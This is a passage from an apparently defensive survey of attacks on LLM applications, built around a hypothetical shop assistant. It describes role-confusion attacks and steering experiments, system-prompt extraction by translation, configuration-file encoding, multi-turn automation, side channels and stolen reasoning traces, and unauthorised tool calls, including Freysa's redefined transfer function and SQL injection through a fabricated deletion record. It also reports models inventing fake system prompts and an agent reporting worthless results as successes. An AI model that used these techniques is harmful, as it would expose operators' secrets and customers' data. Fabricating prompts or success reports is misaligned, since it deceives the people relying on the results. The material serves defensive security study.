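Earlier research had found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. Ye and colleagues used the same probes on gpt-oss-20b to look for an explanation. Systemness fell steadily with distance from the start of the sequence, even within a correctly tagged system prompt. They then stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100 per cent Systemness, while the tagged system prompt scored about 5 per cent.

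On this evidence, gpt-oss-20b identifies system text largely by its position. If the shop's model does the same, a refund rule placed at the end of a long system prompt, rather than the beginning, would register less strongly as the developer's text, and a customer might find it easier to override.

Another test is closer to the shop's situation than any of the attacks. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts in which the system message and the user message gave conflicting instructions, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict when the model would obey the user. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of obeying the user gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of obeying the system message. The ratio's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length and 0.5 for chance. The role scores therefore helped predict obedience beyond what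 length could, though they still ranked many cases wrongly. The researchers describe the training of system prompts as highly model-specific, and they did not test whether the position effect occurs in other models.

### Whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed

The rewriting experiment keeps the argument of the fake reasoning the same, so a weaker argument cannot explain why the success rate fell to 10 per cent. But rewriting a passage in ordinary prose can also change its length, its emphasis and how directly it grants permission, and any of these might affect the model's response for reasons unrelated to roles. The success rate also rises with CoTness across the 626 attempts, but this too could reflect other differences between the two styles. Half of the attempts used the original style, which has higher CoTness and succeeds far more often, so even a score that only distinguished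 the two styles would produce a rising curve.

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful prompts and a consumer graphics card. His results went in the same direction as the original ones. But when he compared only attempts in the same style, CoTness no longer predicted success. About 95 per cent of the difference between the hidden states of the original and rewritten versions lay outside the directions that the role probe measures. He suggested that the probe might be like a thermometer, able to detect a problem but not to fix it.

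To find out, Mogford changed the hidden states directly and left the text alone. He first used *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states, in this case to make them look more or less like reasoning. Success rates barely changed. They also barely changed when he steered along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, so his method may have been too weak to detect an effect. He then copied hidden states from the rewritten version into a run of the original, which cut success from 75 to 25 per cent, but random changes of the same size lowered it as much. Mogford concluded that he could not settle the question.

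Charles Ye, the original paper's first author, replied under the username charlescye. He agreed that the probe's directions measure role confusion and do not drive behaviour, and said that his team's early success with steering had not proved robust. He conceded that rewriting "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously". He based the causal claim mainly on the experiment with 212 templates, where the command never changes. Compliance cannot have caused the Userness score, because the researchers measured the score first. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the speaker and affect compliance. Ye argued that such a factor would be role identity or a part of it.

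The argument is plausible, but it holds only if a template affects compliance solely by changing the apparent role. A template that introduces the command as a message from the user may also make it stand out from the rest of the page or mark it as a new task. Controlling for the declared role would not remove those effects.

*Steering Role Confusion*, a project from the July 2026 cohort of the CAMBRIA research programme, later gave a clearer result for that experiment by directly changing the model's hidden states. The researchers recorded the hidden states of the command's words after a claim that they came from a user and after a claim that they came from a tool, then used the average difference as a steering direction. Adding it to the hidden states of a command labelled as tool text raised the success rate on gpt-oss-20b from almost zero to nearly 80 per cent. Steering a command labelled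 as user text in the opposite direction reduced its success rate to almost zero.

This is the strongest evidence so far that changing the represented role changes what the model does. It comes from a single model, with 50 attempts at each steering strength. The steering direction also contains every difference between the two claims, including any difference in emphasis. The evidence does not cover fake reasoning, so Mogford's doubts about that remain. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported both the project and the original paper, although that does not count against the measurements.

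In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for Operant AI, a company that sells AI security products, tested an adapted version of the probes on two other open-weight models. They measured how much an untrusted passage looked like system text inside the model, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless passages. The measure distinguished successful attacks from harmless text better than it distinguished failed ones. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the AUC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it was 0.802 and 0.757.

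That fits the theory, but the choice of attacks may have contributed to the result. Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that added a sentence presenting the command as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and the added sentence could itself have raised the system-like score. A measure of how far the model's attention shifts from the original task to the untrusted passage distinguished successful attacks better than that score did on both models.

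Other work suggests that misidentifying the source is only part of the problem. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states distinguish commands to follow from commands that are only data to process, using examples with misleading formatting. A classifier using the hidden states told the two apart with an AUC of 0.924, while one using only the formatting scored 0.508. The hidden states therefore contained information about a command's purpose that was not available from its formatting, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models rely on surface clues alone.

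*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examined models acting as a company's customer-service agent, like the shop's assistant. In Qwen3-4B, the early layers distinguished attacks from harmless questions, but interventions before layer 19 had almost no effect on whether the model complied. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study in which Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47 per cent of 634 turns containing a detected injection. These results make it unlikely that a model that identified every source correctly would always obey the right one. They do not refute Ye and colleagues, because recognising an attack is different from identifying a text's role.

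The evidence for role confusion also comes from a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues applied their probes only to the four open-weight models in the table, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran both prediction tests on gpt-oss-20b alone. They note that this model separates all its roles unusually cleanly, and that many others separate reasoning less cleanly. Outsiders cannot run role probes on closed models, because the companies do not give access to the hidden states. Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist fake reasoning, apparently because they have learned to treat text that sounds like their own as suspect.

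## How hidden instructions are extracted, and how an extraction is checked

A customer can read the shop's system prompt without using role confusion to pass for the developer, because the model already has the prompt in its input and uses it for every reply. The customer needs a reply that repeats the prompt, or several replies from which he can work it out. Many models will give such a reply, but they can also invent a convincing system prompt, and the customer may be unable to tell whether the one he received is real.

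### Why a prompt can leak

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a reply as a product over its tokens. For a system prompt *S*, a user message *Q* and a reply *r*₁, …, *r*_T,

P(*r*₁, …, *r*_T | *S*, *Q*) = ∏ₜ P(*r*ₜ | *S*, *Q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁).

*S* appears in every factor, and the developer writes it to influence the reply. In an extraction attack, the attacker looks for a message *Q* that makes a reply equal to *S* very likely. The shop's instruction to keep the refund limit and the wholesaler's name secret makes that reply less likely, but the instruction is only another part of *S*, and the limit and the name are still in the input.

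### Direct disclosure

In the simplest leak, the model repeats its prompt when asked. Perez and Ribeiro studied this in 2022 as one possible goal of prompt injection and called it "prompt leaking". It became widely known in February 2023, when users got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to recite what appeared to be its instructions. They included the chatbot's code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose that name.

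People who extract a prompt from a live service rarely have the original to compare it with. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) therefore set up services whose prompts they knew. They took 500 prompts from a collection of instructions written by a language model, 200 from the opening messages of shared ChatGPT conversations, and 153 from a public list of role descriptions that resemble real system prompts. They tried to recover each prompt from 11 models.

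The attack used 105 messages, each sent in a fresh conversation. The researchers wrote five by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them to make the other 100. They chose the most promising reply as their guess at the hidden prompt. Against GPT-4 itself they used only the 15 most effective messages to save money, although a full attack on a single prompt cost less than a dollar. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the three collections.

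| Model | Guess contains every sentence of the prompt, word for word | Guess contains at least 90% of the prompt's tokens, in order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |

The GPT and Llama-2-chat models marked system and user text separately, but this did not protect the prompts. More capable models leaked slightly more often, perhaps because they follow instructions better, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.28). These models are now old, and the shared ChatGPT messages were at most 256 tokens long, much shorter than the prompts of many current products.

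Later studies found similar rates in applications that people use. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) classed 1,064 of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms as leaking, with rates from 81.0 to 93.5 per cent depending on the platform. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have configured. The study found 92.2 per cent of them vulnerable to extraction.

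### Translation and encoding

Some services use a filter to block replies that match the system prompt. A filter that only looks for the English text will miss a translated prompt, because the translation shares few words with the original. Zhang and colleagues used this weakness against Bing Chat, Bard, ChatGPT and Claude. They obtained each prompt in languages such as Japanese or Finnish and translated the results back into English. For Claude 3, a copy recovered through French closely followed a version of the prompt that had been made public.

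Requesting hidden instructions in a different form can also get past the model's own refusals. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing information such as access keys and internal policies. They kept the 46 that seven models consistently protected against direct requests. After checking that each model could produce various encodings and formats, they requested the same information in those forms.

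Formats that programmers use for configuration files worked best. With one such format, the success rate ranged from 50 per cent on IBM's Granite 4.0 H-Small to 96 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini. Morse code succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time. Adding a single word to a request could also raise its success rate substantially.

Sahu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model interprets the task. Converting text into a configuration file looks like ordinary office work, and refusal training may have covered only requests that openly ask for the prompt. This explanation fits the poor results for Morse code, which hides the words well but is an odd request. The results might also be poor because models are worse at writing long passages in Morse code, even if they can pass a short test.

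The reported success rates include partial leaks as well as complete copies. A second model judged each reply and counted it as a leak if it contained a fragment of the prompt, a paraphrase, or any information that might help someone reconstruct it. The tested models were mostly small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Disclosure over several turns

An attacker can also extract a prompt in pieces. Each question may look harmless, so a filter that examines one message at a time can miss the pattern. Nayan and colleagues note that evidence that is weak in any one message can add up over a conversation, and that the attacker can adapt each question to the last reply. The questions don't have to resemble one another, which makes them harder to link.

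Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated the process. Their program, JustAsk, is a coding agent, a model that can write and run software. It chooses from 28 techniques, half of which use one message and half a series. Some put the request in an unusual form that refusal training may not have covered. Others set the model's training to be helpful against its training to keep secrets. At each step the program picks the technique *s* with the highest value of

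UCB(*s*) = *r̄*ₛ + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*ₛ),

where *r̄*ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, *n*ₛ is the number of times the program has tried it, and *N* is the number of attempts with all techniques. The second term is larger for techniques that the program has seldom tried, so a few early successes don't stop it from exploring the others.

In January 2026 the researchers ran JustAsk on 41 commercially available models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs. They allowed 20 attempts per model and counted all 41 prompts as extracted. A single request was enough for 33 models. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-codex, needed longer conversations.

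JustAsk usually recovered much less than a prompt. Only xAI's Grok (2 per cent of the models) returned actual prompt text. Another 29 per cent gave a detailed description with specific rules. The remaining 68 per cent gave a basic identity and general principles, such as being helpful and declining harmful requests.

All 41 could count as successes because Zheng and colleagues defined success by how well a model's answers agreed with each other, without comparing them to the real prompt. They measured how similar the answers were across repeated uses of one technique and across different techniques. The average of the two is the *consistency score*, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as an extraction. The success rate would have been 73.2 per cent with a threshold of 0.80, and 46.3 per cent with 0.85.

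### Inference from behaviour

A customer can learn some of the shop's rules even if the assistant never quotes its prompt. He could ask whether it would approve a refund of £250, then keep halving the range that contains the limit. If the limit is a whole number of pounds up to £500, and the assistant applies it consistently, he will find it in about nine questions, because 2⁹ is 512. An instruction to keep the limit secret can't prevent this as long as the assistant tells customers which refunds it will approve. The wholesaler's name is safer from this kind of attack because it makes little difference to what the assistant does.

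Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a neural network to reconstruct a prompt from a model's outputs. Zheng and colleagues compared this method with three others on four models, using a known prompt of 1,168 tokens. Its reconstructions scored between 0.36 and 0.67 for similarity to the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. The method scored lowest on every model, but it does not require the model to disclose any of its prompt.

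On DeepSeek V3, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests called Raccoon scored 0.950, higher than JustAsk's 0.752. On GPT-4o, the most resistant of the four models, JustAsk was slightly ahead, with 0.727 against 0.701.

### Comparing a copy with the original

If researchers know the real prompt, they can compare it with the recovered text in several ways. The strictest is an exact match, which researchers define differently. Das and colleagues require the reply to be the prompt and nothing else, and have a separate measure for replies that contain the prompt among other text. Zhang and colleagues count a guess as exact if it contains every sentence of the prompt, because models often add a greeting or put the sentences in a numbered list.

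The choice of definition can greatly change the result. Das and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier paper in which the requests from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito got an exact match on a Llama model 0.4 per cent of the time, and those from Perez and Ribeiro did so 14.6 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues reported exact matches for 45 to 60 per cent of prompts in their own tests on three Llama-2-chat models. The models and prompts were not all the same, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

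Exact matching also misses copies that differ only in a capital letter or a space. Overlap measures are more forgiving. Zhang and colleagues take the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps, and divide its length by the length of the prompt:

overlap = |LCS(prompt, guess)| / |prompt|.

They accept a guess if the overlap is at least 0.9. This works well for judging how much text has leaked, but it gives every token the same weight. If the shop's prompt were 100 tokens long and the guess got only one token wrong, in the refund limit, the overlap would be 0.99. The guess would be accepted, even though it would be useless to a customer who only wanted the limit.

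Embedding similarity can recognise a paraphrase. Software computes a single embedding for each whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For embeddings **a** and **b**, the cosine similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

Das and colleagues set the threshold for a successful extraction at 0.9. By that standard, their attacks on unprotected prompts in GPT-4.1 succeeded 29 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the request and the collection of prompts.

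Zheng and colleagues tested JustAsk on five assistants in actual use, scoring the results with the same kind of similarity. The mean was 0.703. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, scored 0.872, while Codex CLI, Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI scored between 0.621 and 0.680. None reached 0.9, but Gemini CLI scored 0.919 when the researchers added Raccoon's requests to JustAsk's techniques. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so their real prompts were available for comparison. The other three are closed, and the researchers do not explain what they compared those results with, so those three scores and the mean are hard to interpret.

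### Checking a copy without the original

An attacker normally has no original. Zhang and colleagues proposed to use agreement instead, on the reasoning that a model is unlikely to invent the same prompt in response to many different requests. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions for which they knew the right answer. For each extraction *e*ᵢ, this estimator looks at the other extractions of the same prompt and predicts what share of the real prompt *e*ᵢ contains. Because the order in which it reads them can affect the prediction *f*, the researchers average over different orders *π*:

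P(*e*ᵢ) = E_π[ *f*(*e*ᵢ | *π*(*e*ⱼ, *j* ≠ *i*)) ].

The attacker picks the extraction with the highest P and treats that value as the probability that the extraction is correct. For most of the models tested, more than 90 per cent of extractions with a P above 90 per cent were correct, compared with about 80 per cent for Alpaca-7B.

This is good evidence that agreement is informative when a prompt exists and the model often repeats it. But every service in the experiment had a prompt, and most guesses were already right, which makes high precision easier to achieve. The experiment did not measure how often the estimator would accept an invented prompt from a service that had no prompt.

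The survey of 1,200 applications used a simpler check. Its researchers asked developers to confirm the extracted text where they could. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times and required at least seven consistent replies, which two people then reviewed. A commercial application is likely to have a system prompt, so these results are more credible than results from the same test on a bare model. But a model can also repeat the same invented text in seven replies.

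Zheng and colleagues rely more heavily on agreement and made several checks to support it. JustAsk's version of Grok's system prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI publishes. For Gemini CLI, the similarity was the 0.872 already mentioned. They also got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to disclose its own prompt and obtain those of its four subagents, 6,973 tokens in all. One subagent's recovered prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to a copy others had taken from the program's files. In tests with known prompts, the consistency score and the similarity to the real prompt rose together as conversations went on, with a correlation of 0.94.

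These checks show that JustAsk can recover the substance of a real prompt. The Grok version also included details that would be hard to guess, such as product information and the markings around a policy section. However, all of the checks cover cases where there was a prompt to find.

### Prompts that do not exist

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes his attempts to extract the secret system prompts of GPT and Claude models through their APIs. He concluded that neither has a system prompt when a developer uses the API without supplying one. Both models nevertheless generated false claims to have one and, when pressed, plausible fake examples. The Kimi model running his experiments reported each result as a success, but all of them turned out to be worthless.

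JustAsk's 41 targets included GPT and Claude models reached through an API. If Green is right and OpenRouter added no prompt of its own, there was nothing to extract from them. Zheng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 shared its principles but denied having a document it could quote, which would have been true on Green's account. They still counted the model as extracted, with a consistency score of 0.874.

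Invented answers can agree because they come from the same training. For example, if a customer asks the shop's assistant for its instructions in three different ways and the model describes how online shop assistants usually behave each time, the answers can match even though the model invented them.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Real prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
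| Protect customers' personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuse illegal requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pass complaints to a member of staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund up to £40 on late orders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Name of the kettle wholesaler | No | No | No | Yes |

The three answers agree with one another in every row, but they match the real prompt in only one. They could be exactly the same even if the shop had no system prompt. The customer would be wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation, because all three could share the same source of error.

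Readers can't tell whether a consistency score of 0.7 is meaningful without knowing how similar two unrelated system prompts are, or two descriptions from models that have no prompt. Zheng and colleagues report neither figure. In a worked example in their appendix, two answers describe an assistant that is helpful and honest and declines harmful requests. The answers score 0.891, which they treat as a successful extraction with high confidence, but almost any commercial assistant could have given those answers. The Grok extraction has nearly the same score, 0.89, so its specific details, rather than its score, make it convincing.

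Other results from the same study suggest that many of the recovered texts came from training. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, an error unlikely to appear in a real system prompt. StepFun's Step3 named three different developers, depending on the technique, and still passed with a consistency score of 0.770. The longest conversation, 11 turns with GPT-5.2-codex, ended with a request for a supposedly fictional template. The study counted the model's answer as an extraction, although the model may have simply invented a template as asked.

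Green tested only GPT and Claude models, and some of the other companies may add instructions behind their APIs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy, when the original prompt is not public. Their figure of 100 per cent is best understood as the share of models that will describe themselves consistently, and it does not establish that 41 companies' prompts leaked.

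A developer testing her own application can do much better by putting a long random string in the system prompt, as Sahu and colleagues did with some of their access keys, and looking for it in the replies, since a model has practically no chance of inventing the right string. An outsider can't do this, but if he knows which underlying model the application uses, he can send it the same requests without a system prompt. Anything that appears in both the application's answers and the underlying model's is poor evidence of a leak.

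### Leaks through hidden reasoning

The remaining two leaks do not depend on the guarded model agreeing to disclose anything in its reply. The first is a *side channel*, which leaks information through a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes. Green put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then gave it tasks that required much more reasoning if a particular bit of the secret was 1 than if it was 0, but had the same visible answer either way. The model followed its instructions, but the length of its hidden reasoning showed the bit's value.

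Green recovered secrets this way one bit at a time. In his published example, he used ten trials for each of the eight bits in a byte. He could measure the reasoning from data the API returns, but the response time gave a very similar signal, and a customer can measure that from an ordinary chat window.

The shop's refund limit would fit in one byte, so at Green's rate a customer would need about 80 messages to find it. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 80,000 messages. The method is therefore a realistic threat to short secrets, but it would copy a whole prompt very slowly. Green didn't try it on the public websites of ChatGPT or Claude. When he reported his findings, OpenAI told him it could not reproduce them, and Anthropic did not consider them a security problem.

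The second leak exposed the reasoning itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning, but their APIs send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block. The software returns the block with the next request, so the company doesn't have to store it. Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a block in a different conversation, and even from a different account. He inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. He mostly could not make a model reveal what a block contained if the original reasoning included an instruction to keep it secret.

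In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues describe a way to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which they found in early July 2026. They passed a block of reasoning from a well-guarded model to a weaker model from the same company, which could also read it, and got the weaker model to write out the contents. They never asked the well-guarded model to disclose its reasoning, so its training to refuse made no difference.

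Panfilov and colleagues did not have the original reasoning to compare with the recovered text, so they compared lengths. On 120 programming problems, the number of tokens in the recovered text closely followed the number of reasoning tokens the company had reported. Texts of the same length can have different contents, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token.

Their experiment with public logs provides a better check. Software developers often publish logs of their work with coding agents, and some of these logs still contain encrypted blocks. The researchers recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks in 6,708 published sessions, and 4.9 per cent of the sessions contained at least one sensitive item. Sessions by real users yielded 704 private items, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords, and 640 of the 704 also appeared in the visible part of the logs. If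 the weaker model received only the encrypted block, as in the team's basic procedure, it could hardly have produced matching keys by chance.

The shop's customers could not have used this method from the message box, because it required API access and a copy of an encrypted block. But the shop's developer could have exposed her own secrets by publishing a log in which the model had reasoned about them. She could not have checked the log beforehand, because she could not read the encrypted part.

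After Panfilov and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, the same attacks stopped working. The researchers recommend keeping the reasoning on the company's own servers, or tying each encrypted block to one user and conversation. Neither measure would stop Green's side channel, which exists because the model reasons about the secret. A model could refuse before it starts reasoning, but Green points out that deciding whether to refuse often takes reasoning.

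## How a user's message leads to unauthorised tool calls

When a customer persuades the shop's model to approve a £400 refund, the model only writes a tool call, which the application code then runs or rejects. An unauthorised refund therefore happens only if the model writes a call it should not write and the code runs it anyway. A message that sounds like the developer's can cause the model to write such a call. Whether the code runs it depends on which functions the developer has connected to the model and what permissions those functions have.

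### Where a tool call can go wrong

The simplest mistake is to give the model a function that no customer should be able to trigger. Suppose the shop's staff and customers use the same assistant, and the developer adds a function that lets staff close customers' accounts. If the application code includes this function in every conversation, only an instruction in the system prompt keeps customers from using it.

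A customer may also be allowed to call a function, but only with certain arguments. The developer connected `find_order` so that customers could look up their own orders, but the function accepts any order number, including a stranger's. `refund_order` needs limits on both the order and the amount.

A customer can also mislead the model about what a function does. The model's only information about `refund_order` is the function's description, which is text in the same sequence as the customer's message. If the customer describes the function differently, the model may call it when it would otherwise have refused.

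Some applications pass the model's output to software that can run commands, such as a database that runs queries, a shell that runs operating system commands, or a browser that runs scripts in a web page. If the application doesn't check the output first, the user may be able to do things that no listed function offers.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) compares such cases with older attacks on websites and concludes that the model usually does not create the underlying flaw. A lookup function that never checks who is asking was unsafe before anyone connected a model to it, but an outsider may have had no way to reach it. The model lets the outsider reach it using only ordinary language.

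### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* if it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the problem with what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files there.

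The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name specified it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's permission to write the user's output and Tymshare's permission to write the statistics, and it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two it was using. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, because that code had been correct until Tymshare added the second permission. He also did not think the compiler should check for the name of the billing file, because the directory held other sensitive files and someone would have to update the check whenever a new one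 appeared.

The shop's `find_order` function logs in to the shop's database with a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This account can read every order because the function has to serve every customer. The order number comes from the conversation. If the function passes on the number without the customer's identity, the database returns the record because the service account may read any order.

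A customer may not have to deceive the shop's model, just as nobody had to deceive the compiler in Hardy's story. The model may correctly understand that a request is for a stranger's order and still write the call. Unlike the compiler, the model can refuse, which makes the attack less reliable but doesn't change the service account's permissions. The shop could also repeat Tymshare's mistake with the licence by giving the service account wider access for an unrelated purpose. `find_order` can then become unsafe even though nobody has changed the function, the prompt or the model.

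### What an attacker can gain

A tool gets its authority from a *credential*, such as a password or key that its code presents to a database or payment service. What an attacker can gain through the tool is what the credential permits, minus what the user may already do, minus what code blocks. Written as sets of actions,

G = C \ (U ∪ B),

where G is the possible gain, C contains the actions the credential permits, U those the user may already take, and B those the code blocks. B includes anything the tool has no means of doing. The service account might have permission to delete orders, but a customer cannot use that permission through `find_order` if the function can only read.

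Suppose a customer is entitled to see 3 orders and the service account can read 50,000. If the code doesn't check which orders the customer is allowed to see, the customer could gain access to 49,997 of other people's orders. The table compares this with other arrangements. All the numbers are invented.

| Credential and check | Attacker | Orders the credential can read | Orders the attacker may already see | Other orders the code blocks | Possible gain |
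|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account, no check | Customer | 50,000 | 3 | 0 | 49,997 |
| Service account, code checks who owns the order | Customer | 50,000 | 3 | 49,997 | 0 |
| Customer's own credential | Customer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer's own credential | Author of a planted review | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With the customer's own credential, the database blocks access to all orders except her 3, whatever she gets the model to write. In the last row, the attacker wrote a planted review and has no right to see any of the customer's orders, so nothing is subtracted and all 3 are at risk. To read them, the attacker would also need a way to get the details out of the conversation.

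The model's training is not in the formula because it affects how often an attack succeeds, while G describes what a successful attack can reach. A message that works for one order may also work for the next.

Refunds are harder to protect than lookups. `refund_order` cannot use the customer's credential, because customers have no authority to pay themselves from the shop's account. The function needs more authority than its user, just as Hardy's compiler needed to write a file that belonged to Tymshare. Any limit on the customer's gain therefore has to come from B, which in the shop means the £40 check in the function's code. Giving each tool as little excess authority as possible can reduce the number of functions that depend on such checks.

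### Chatbots that look up the wrong customer

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell a case that Sumit Shah published in November 2025, which is much like the one in the first row of the table. A company's public chatbot took order numbers from messages in ordinary language and passed them to a lookup function that did not check who was asking. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details, even for several orders at once.

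The order numbers were fixed letters followed by six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and the chatbot did not limit how quickly anyone could try them. On an ordinary website with the same flaw, a visitor would change the number in a web address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian do not name the company, and the details come from Shah's account.

In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes reproducing the problem in a travel agent it built with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building AI agents without programming. The researchers connected the agent to a file of invented customers and card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent could create a reservation, fetch one by its number, and update one, and the researchers gave it instructions restricting what it could do.

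The agent at first refused to list its functions, but gave their names and descriptions after the researchers reworded the request. They then asked for the details of reservations 23 to 25 and received the credit card information for all three. Tenable had expected users to see only one reservation because the function it chose fetches one item at a time, but the agent called the function three times.

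The function did not check whose reservations it returned, which is a more serious fault than the repeated calls Tenable emphasises. A single call with a stranger's reservation number would have disclosed a card number. The researchers used no deception when they requested the three reservations, and the model interpreted the request correctly, but the agent was still a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

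The researchers also got a free trip by using a prompt injection to make the agent change the price from $1,000 to $0. Customers were supposed to be able to change details such as travel dates and the number of guests, but the update function could also write to the price field. In terms of the formula, the function's credential permitted changes to every field, customers had the right to change only some, and no code blocked the rest.

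Tenable sells products for securing AI systems, and it designed the agent, its permissions and the attack. It reports no success rates. The test shows that someone using Copilot Studio can build an agent with these flaws, but not how many companies have done so.

### Freysa's transfer function

In November 2024 a player won about $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency. Players paid to send it messages trying to persuade it to transfer the pool to them, which its rules prohibited. Unlike the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, which could only promise a car, Freysa had a function that moved money.

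According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78 per cent with each message, up to a maximum of $4,500. Seventy per cent of the fees went into the pool, which reached $47,316.05. The agent's account on X reported 482 chats. By these figures, the last message would have cost about $420, and players would have contributed about $37,000 to the pool. The other $10,000 may have been in the pool from the start, or the cryptocurrency may have risen in value.

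The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, sent a message that redefined `approveTransfer`, the function that paid out the pool, as one that handled incoming payments. The message then offered a contribution of $100. The model called the function, and the player received the whole pool without having to persuade the agent that giving away the money was right.

A firmer rule against paying out might have made little difference, because under the new definition the model could call the function without appearing to break the rule. The function's code had not changed, so it still sent money out, and no check stopped it from doing so when the conversation was supposedly about a deposit.

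The message also imitated a source with more authority than a player. The Decoder reports that p0pular.eth pretended to have administrator access and kept the agent from showing security warnings. Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole* describes a fictional new session meant to replace the agent's earlier instructions. Since one message combined all these elements and won only once, nobody can say which were necessary.

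Freysa was a game whose organisers had invited people to try for the money, so the player did not steal it. Players also had more information than most applications give their users. Coinspeaker quotes a commentator as saying that the code for the website and for the contract holding the money was public. A customer of the shop would probably have to extract the function descriptions before redefining one of them.

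### Model output that other software runs

Some developers let the model write database queries instead of limiting it to a few fixed functions. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job-listing website whose chatbot worked this way. The model turned each visitor's question into a query in SQL, the language of many databases. LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software, ran the query, and the model wrote an answer from the results. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

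With LangChain's standard prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote whatever database query a visitor asked for. Visitors could delete the table of users, change someone's telephone number or list everyone's personal details, and each attack worked in all 30 trials. Pedro and colleagues then added a rule to the prompt that forbade any change to the database. A simple request to ignore the rule failed, but a message with a made-up record of an earlier successful deletion worked every time.

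They also tried to protect visitors' privacy through the prompt. The application code passed the logged-in user's identity to the model, and the prompt instructed the model to return only that user's records. When a visitor asked for another user's email address, the model wrote a query that required the record to belong to both users, so the database returned nothing. But when the visitor falsely claimed to be the other user, the model dropped the restriction. The application code could have applied the restriction itself, because it had the visitor's real identity from the login.

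Both of these attacks on restricted prompts worked on all seven models in the study, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, but those models are now old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success, though they did not try to improve the messages.

When a model turns a visitor's message into a SQL query, the developer has to limit what that query can do, for example by giving the chatbot a read-only database account. The usual fix for SQL injection, keeping the visitor's input separate from the command, is not enough here because the input is supposed to influence the query.

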